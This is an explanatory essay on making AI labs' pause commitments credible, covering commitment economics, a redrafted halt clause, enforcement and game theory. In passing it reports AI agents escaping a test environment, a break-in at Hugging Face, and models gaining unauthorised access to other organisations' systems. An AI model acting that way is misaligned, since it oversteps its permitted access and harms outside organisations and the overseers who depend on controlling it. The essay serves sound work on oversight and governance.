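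The solution depends on the fact that a tempted person with need θ behaves exactly like an untempted person with the larger need θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and genuine needs range from 0.5 to 1.5. Someone whose need is 1 will spend as if it were 1.25. That is too much, but the planner can't tell them apart from someone whose need really is 1.25. Someone whose need is above 1.2 will spend as if it were more than 1.5, which no genuine need could justify. Giving that person freedom has no benefit, so the planner should set a minimum level of saving and leave people free to save more.

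The best minimum affects more people than this. If every need between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely, Amador and colleagues' formula gives a minimum that constrains people in 27% of cases when β is 0.9, 50% when it is 0.8, 86% when it is 0.6, and 100% when it is 0.5. A lower β means stronger temptation, so the person should have less freedom. A lab that overestimates its own β will therefore set its minimum too low.

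For a lab, spending now means carrying on with a model, saving means being cautious, and θ is how good the lab's reasons for carrying on turn out to be. A minimum rule might be that the lab never trains a possibly Critical model outside an offline environment, whatever else it learns, though it could always be more careful.

Amador and colleagues show that a minimum on its own is the best possible rule if strong needs don't become rare too abruptly. With a β of 0.8, a need 1% greater must be no more than about 6% less likely. Many common distributions satisfy this condition, and almost all do when the temptation is mild. If it fails, a more complicated rule does better. Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's other results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, and showed that the best rule sometimes makes the person with the greatest need bear a loss that benefits nobody.

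The case for a minimum also assumes a limit on how strong a genuine reason can be. Without that limit, complete freedom is sometimes best. This is the most serious argument for an emergency exception, such as Anthropic's original clause about a reckless actor close to causing a catastrophe. The model also assumes that the tempted person can't change the rule, so a minimum needs the limits on amendment.

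### Exceptions that others can check

If other people could verify θ, the information only the planner has, the planner could write the right response to each case into the rule, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. Exceptions to a pause commitment should therefore depend on facts outsiders can check, not on the lab's own assessment.

But checking takes time and money. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds that cost to a similar model. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. People may do as they like within the limit, but anyone who wants to go far enough beyond it must submit to an audit and then do what the facts justify. The audit also keeps people who never request one within the limit, because they can't exceed it by pretending to have a better reason.

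Some real rules work this way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how World Trade Organization members may set tariffs freely below an agreed cap, but must have their circumstances verified to go above it. According to Halac and Yared, Germany used to allow larger deficits during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 it has allowed them only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control. Parliament must approve the exception and a plan to pay down the extra borrowing.

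OpenAI's exception for rivals partly meets this standard. Outsiders can test a rival's released model and examine its safeguards, but OpenAI audits itself. Anthropic's 2024 exception was worse because it also applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold, which outsiders can hardly verify. A better exception would require an independent evaluator to confirm that the rival's model is dangerous, and require the lab to publish a date for restoring its original safeguards, much like Germany's repayment plan.

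### Rehearsing a stop

A lab may discover only during an emergency that nobody knows who can halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask each company to name the person responsible for each decision, give the date the arrangement began, and publish a number that others can measure. They regard an untested power to stop as "a claim, not a fact", so they also ask each company to show that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or to admit that nobody has.

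The four authors think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Many stops could mean that supervisors are alert, or that the work is going badly. Three of the four develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea, and they acknowledge that theory doesn't prove it would work.

OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework, preferring to attack its own safeguards continuously. These attacks can show whether a safeguard holds, but not whether an executive will stop an expensive run. The incident on 20 September was a better test because it revealed the gap between noticing a problem and stopping the work.

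A lab could learn something similar without an accident by stopping its largest run for two days, unannounced, while an outsider watched. It would find out which jobs kept running, who objected, and what a day of delay costs. Knowing that cost would make the lab's next promise better informed. The drill would still be much easier than a real pause, because everyone would know when it would end.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

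Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research (work to make its models more powerful). The rule is small, but it avoids several of the problems above. It applies to every frontier model, so nobody has to declare a model dangerous to trigger it. The wait has a fixed length, and it comes when speed is especially tempting, since each new model can help build the next.

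It is also easy to check, at least for somebody with access to the company's records. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could compare the date a model became available with the date researchers first used it. They would need definitions, because Anthropic could otherwise start counting the time while a model was still in training, for instance, or describe a capabilities project as safety research.

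Fourteen days may be too short to learn much, since OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra was Critical. A stronger version would treat the 14 days as a minimum and also require the company to finish a review it had specified in advance. But that would bring back the argument over what counts as finished, and Anthropic may be wise to find out first whether it can keep the simple rule.

### A halt clause rewritten

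A stricter version of OpenAI's one-sentence halt rule could still be fairly short:

> If a model reaches our alert score, we have 14 days to rule out that it is Critical. If our risk officer or outside evaluator still has doubts after that, we stop training and using that model and its successors, except for safety tests in an offline environment. We resume when the evaluator confirms that our safeguards have passed the tests in the annex. This permission lapses after 90 days unless the evaluator renews it. We may relax this rule because of a rival's model only if the evaluator confirms the danger and we publish a date for restoring our safeguards. We may strengthen the rule at any time. A change that weakens it takes effect six months after we publish it, but not while a model is above the alert score, unless the evaluator agrees. Once a year we stop our largest training run without warning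 and publish how long the stop took.

| Part | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Redraft | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Judgment that a model is Critical | Doubt that remains 14 days after an alert score | Work continues while the lab makes up its mind |
| Declaration | Chief executive or delegate | Risk officer or outside evaluator, either alone | The person with most to lose decides |
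| What stops | "Further development" | Training and use, except offline safety tests | The lab halts some work and calls it a halt |
| Resumption | The lab has "specified" safeguards | Safeguards pass tests written earlier | The lab sets its own pass mark during the pause |
| Default | Work continues unless someone acts | Permission lapses after 90 days | Nobody reconsiders an old approval |
| Exception | OpenAI confirms a rival's danger | The evaluator confirms it, and the lab sets an end date | The lab verifies its own excuse |
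| Amendment | Ordinary decision process | Six months' notice, and a ban near the trigger | The lab rewrites the rule instead of obeying it |
| Rehearsal | Lower priority for drills | One unannounced stop a year | Nobody knows whether the stop works |

Under this clause, OpenAI could have kept the smaller Astra training runs going until September only if the danger had been ruled out. It would also have needed the evaluator's agreement to restart the largest run on 28 August.

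The redraft also has weaknesses. It depends heavily on one evaluator, who could be too lenient, too cautious or overworked. The lab could argue about which models count as successors. The exception for safety tests excludes alignment training, which might be what makes the model safe, but a wider exception would allow training that also makes the model more useful. The clause sets no penalty for ignoring it.

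## Making a breach costly

A lab that ignored the redrafted clause would face no penalty unless someone outside its management imposed one. Regulators, directors, shareholders, evaluators and employees all have some power to do that, as does a rival lab, which can respond to a broken promise by abandoning its own. So far, no lab appears to have faced a penalty for breaking a promise to pause.

### Laws that hold a lab to its own framework

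Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million, but only the state's Attorney General can seek the fine (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. A California State Assembly analysis lists the reduction among several late amendments, one of which exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill grew weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. OpenAI probably used computing power worth several times the current maximum fine just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

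The law also leaves a lab free to rewrite its framework. A company that makes an important change has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It could therefore weaken a pause commitment on the day a model met the conditions for pausing, keep working, and explain the change a month later. A required notice period would make it explain before the change took effect. When OpenAI (2026) published its framework for this law in May, it said it would keep updating the document.

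In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promises in its framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, including loss of control. But it published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It tested these models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that summer. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

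If each model counts as one violation, the fines could total at most $3 million. The allegations concern missing risk assessments, not the halt rule, which OpenAI keeps in its other framework. As the Midas Project's founder told Fortune, companies choose their own rules and the law only requires them to follow them. A lab can therefore avoid fines by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Raising the fine without setting a minimum for what labs must promise in their frameworks would probably lead them to write vaguer ones.

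Few events count as serious enough to report. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and late amendments made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by late August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it.

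The Attorney General nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

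If a court accepts the claim about misleading the public, a lab could lose money over its safety statements even after deleting them from its framework. That would do more to hold labs to their word than SB 53 does, but it would also give company lawyers another reason to advise against promising anything. A judgment may also be years away, and present bias leads people to give less weight to a distant penalty.

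Williams and Freund note that the labs' own frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU's powers are much stronger. A company that signs its voluntary code of practice must write a safety framework and send the regulator any changes. Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the European market and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and making a developer withdraw a model doesn't stop it from training the next one.

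### Directors and shareholders

A board can ask to see anything the chief executive sees, and it can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't about a pause commitment, but its outcome may make directors reluctant to enforce one against a popular chief executive.

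Anthropic's board and its trust must approve a Risk Report that leans on rivals' risk. If either has ever refused, Anthropic hasn't announced it.

Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, and regulators can fine it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. But shareholders sue when they lose money, and a lab that breaks a promise to pause may well make them richer, at least until something goes wrong. Securities law is better suited to making a lab admit that it has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did in November, than to making it stop.

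In the study of emissions targets, a falling share price was a sign of a serious promise. Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on news of its training delay and 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. By the study's standard, investors didn't expect Anthropic's restraint to cost it much. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the company had announced several things at once.

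### Evaluators inside the lab

Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they work against their developers, wants evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees.

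Altman promised "employee level" access in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase that appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team from Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

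Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. OpenAI can therefore keep an employee's warning out of a report, but readers may learn that something is missing.

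Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. For a pause commitment, the larger problem is that these evaluators, like Anthropic's, can't stop a training run. The agreements are also short, so an evaluator that hopes for a second one has a reason to be lenient during the first.

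### Money in someone else's hands

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three steps towards outside control. A lab can publish who holds which power, then sign a contract giving an outsider the authority to stop its work, and finally come under a law that makes such arrangements permanent. They ask only for publication now, because a lab can do that alone and without slowing down.

A contract could also require the lab to deposit money with a third party, such as a bank, which would pay it to a charity if an evaluator found that the lab had ignored its trigger. No frontier lab is known to have posted such a bond. A lab can rewrite its framework alone, but it needs the other side's consent to change a contract. Like the smokers in the Philippines, it couldn't decide at the last minute to keep the money.

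If the deposit earns interest, a lab that expects to keep its promise gives up little by paying it. An overconfident lab should therefore be willing to sign, and in this case its overconfidence would benefit the public. A refusal would be some evidence that the lab's executives doubt their own restraint, although they may only doubt the evaluator's judgment or need the cash.

The lab shouldn't choose the size of its deposit, since most of John's savers chose the smallest penalty available. For a company of Anthropic's size, a deposit large enough to matter would probably run to billions of dollars. The lab would also dispute a finding that cost it that much, so the contract should depend on something an outsider can check, such as whether a training run above a certain size was still under way on a certain date. A contract that took the deposit week by week would keep giving the lab a reason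 to stop, which it would no longer have after losing the whole deposit at once.

### Employees

Employees usually know about a breach before anyone else. SB 53 entitles a whistleblower to monthly updates on the company's investigation and requires companies to give staff who handle serious risks a yearly reminder of their rights, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Staff who suffer retaliation can sue, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. Anthropic also has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy. But employees can only report what they can see, and Anthropic no longer has to show most of its staff the unredacted Risk Reports.

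On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

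Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can share something important in a way that breaks a reasonable rule. A lab has secrets to protect, including information that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But whichever side is right, colleagues who don't know the details will probably become more careful about talking to evaluators. SB 53 may not help them, because it protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and to colleagues with the power to act, and METR is none of these. A lab that wanted its staff to help enforce a promise could name an evaluator in their employment contracts and let staff tell that evaluator anything relevant without asking first.

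Employees can also leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the labs were "gambling with our lives". One resignation doesn't stop a training run, but in 2023 several hundred OpenAI employees threatened to resign, and the chief executive the board had fired was back in less than a week. Employees could use the same power to make a lab honor a pause, but many of them own shares that a long pause might make less valuable.

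| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Published documents, incident reports and whatever a subpoena produces | Sue; up to $1 million for each breach of a framework | Sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents |
| European Commission | Frameworks, and documents it requests | Fine up to 3% of revenue; have a model withdrawn | Gained these powers in August 2026 |
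| Board or trust | Almost anything it asks for | A board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days |
| Shareholders | Public filings | Sell or sue | Nothing known about a pause commitment |
| Embedded evaluators | Selected models, records and staff | Publish, within limits | Agreed to first pilots at OpenAI |
| Employees | Much of the daily work | Report, resign or threaten to | Helped bring Altman back |
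| Holder of a bond | What an evaluator reports | Pay the deposit to someone else | No known case |

Only the board has clear authority to stop a training run, and it depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows.

### When a rival's promise is enough

The Size of the penalty needed to keep a lab to its promise also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows one lab's payoff in each case, using illustrative numbers where higher is better.

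| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Lab continues | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is at least as good if

4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each lab would rather pause as long as the other does, so neither needs a penalty. But if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to pause, both continue, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both paused. A promise that rivals don't believe is nearly useless here, even if the lab would have kept it. When one lab drops its promise, others may start to doubt labs that intend to keep theirs.

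A pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. If four rivals decide independently and all must pause for it to work, each has to be about 90% likely to pause to give it about a two-thirds chance of working.

Now suppose that a lab that continues alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because its lead lets it build the next model faster still. Continuing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Pausing would be better only if p were at least 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. That makes it a prisoner's dilemma, and each lab continues whatever it expects of the other. If continuing carries a penalty F, a lab pauses when

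4p ≥ 2 + 3p − F, which means F ≥ 2 − p

| Chance that the rival pauses | Value of pausing | Value of continuing if a lone continuer gets 3 | Value of continuing if a lone continuer gets 5 | Penalty needed in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Each lab gets 4 if the labs pause together and 2 if they race, so pausing together is worth 2 to each. The penalty for a breach has to be between half of that gain and all of it, which for a leading AI company is surely far more than $1 million.

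Nobody knows which of these games the labs are playing, and the game could change. A lead of a few months might once have meant some extra customers. If AI does more of the work of building its successors, the same lead could grow, and continuing while the other labs pause would become more tempting. Even if labs can trust one another's promises today, they might need enforcement by then, at about the time a pause would matter most.

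A reciprocal commitment lets a lab resume once it sees that its rival hasn't stopped, so it no longer risks the full loss of pausing alone. In the first game, that may be all the labs need. But if every lab promises to stop only after the others have, none will stop first. Anthropic's current promise has this problem, because one of its conditions is evidence that its rivals are already containing the risk. To solve it, the labs would need to agree on a starting date, or on someone to announce that the conditions had been met.

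### Finding out whether the others have stopped

In the second game, fast detection can largely replace a penalty. Suppose the gains build up evenly during the pause, and an honest lab resumes as soon as it catches its rival cheating. A lab that cheats for a fraction d of the pause before being caught gets 5d + 2(1 − d), or 2 + 3d. It would get 4 by staying honest, so cheating leaves it worse off if the honest lab notices before two-thirds of the pause is over.

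Detection also makes it safer to trust a rival. If cheating is detected a quarter of the way through the pause, an honest lab facing a cheat gets 1.5 instead of 0. Pausing is then worthwhile if the rival is at least 29% likely to be honest. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the gains from cheating build up evenly over time. If the first few weeks of a secret lead are worth more than the rest, detection has to be very fast.

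Labs have been slow to notice what happens on their own computers, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The companies' rivals would have had even less chance of spotting these incidents, although neither company was hiding a training run.

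A very large training run is easier to find than smaller experiments, because it uses a great deal of electricity and computing power and hundreds of people may know about it. But the smaller experiments also matter. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's training delay achieves little because the company's other research continues. A pause that covered only what rivals could easily verify might achieve just as little. Evaluators in each lab could check more, but a six-week review of selected tests isn't designed to find a project the lab wants to hide.

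Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than experiments, but the labs trust one another more than those governments did.

### Competition law

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to delay new products could look like a violation. Good intentions are not always a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious when companies agree to go slowly. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

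Each lab can lawfully decide to pause on its own, but the risk under competition law grows when labs coordinate. It isn't clear how a court would treat a set of public promises that each depend on the others. An agreement on how to test models is easier to defend than one on release dates, and the labs can ask the Justice Department for its view in advance. Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement, but it isn't a good reason to avoid seeking a law that makes all the labs pause, because courts generally protect joint lobbying.

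### Proposals for shared rules

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every lab would have to admit embedded evaluators. No one could use a new and significantly more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed, initially 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency would stop labs from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

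Parekh thinks the testing and threshold principles together come close to a licence to train. They would also address the main weakness of a pause commitment, since the lab could no longer rewrite the rule or decide when it applied. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and doesn't want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but thinks liability alone isn't enough.

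Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. A slowdown that applied equally to all labs could help whichever was ahead. That is a reason to let someone else write the details, but it doesn't make the principles wrong. Amodei would also give government the power to block a model, and a rival could argue to the government for a different threshold.

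OpenAI made a looser proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, and called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

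One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A number has advantages over a holistic judgment, but labs can also make models more capable through reinforcement learning, which doesn't necessarily improve that score. A lab could therefore stay below a limit on perplexity while its models became more dangerous. A shared measure might give labs enough confidence in one another to pause if they are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would only show them how far ahead a cheating lab had got.

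The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, supports Amodei's first three principles. Lifland expects fierce arguments over which models the government should block, but would still rather give it that power than trust companies to weigh risks to the public. He estimates that the proposed 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept the rule in place throughout.

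He would rather cap the computing power that labs may use for AI research than set thresholds. A cap doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is dangerous. Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer, whereas a cap slows all labs, however careful they are. If labs tend to misjudge their own models, a cap is safer, though a strict one could also hold back safety research unless regulators exempted it.

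The larger disagreement is over China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might pull ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so other countries would have to slow down too. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

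Domestic rules might still come first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This effect shrinks as China relies more on its own research. Congress could fine an American lab that broke its word, but no court could fine a government, so an international agreement would depend much more on how quickly each side could catch the other cheating.
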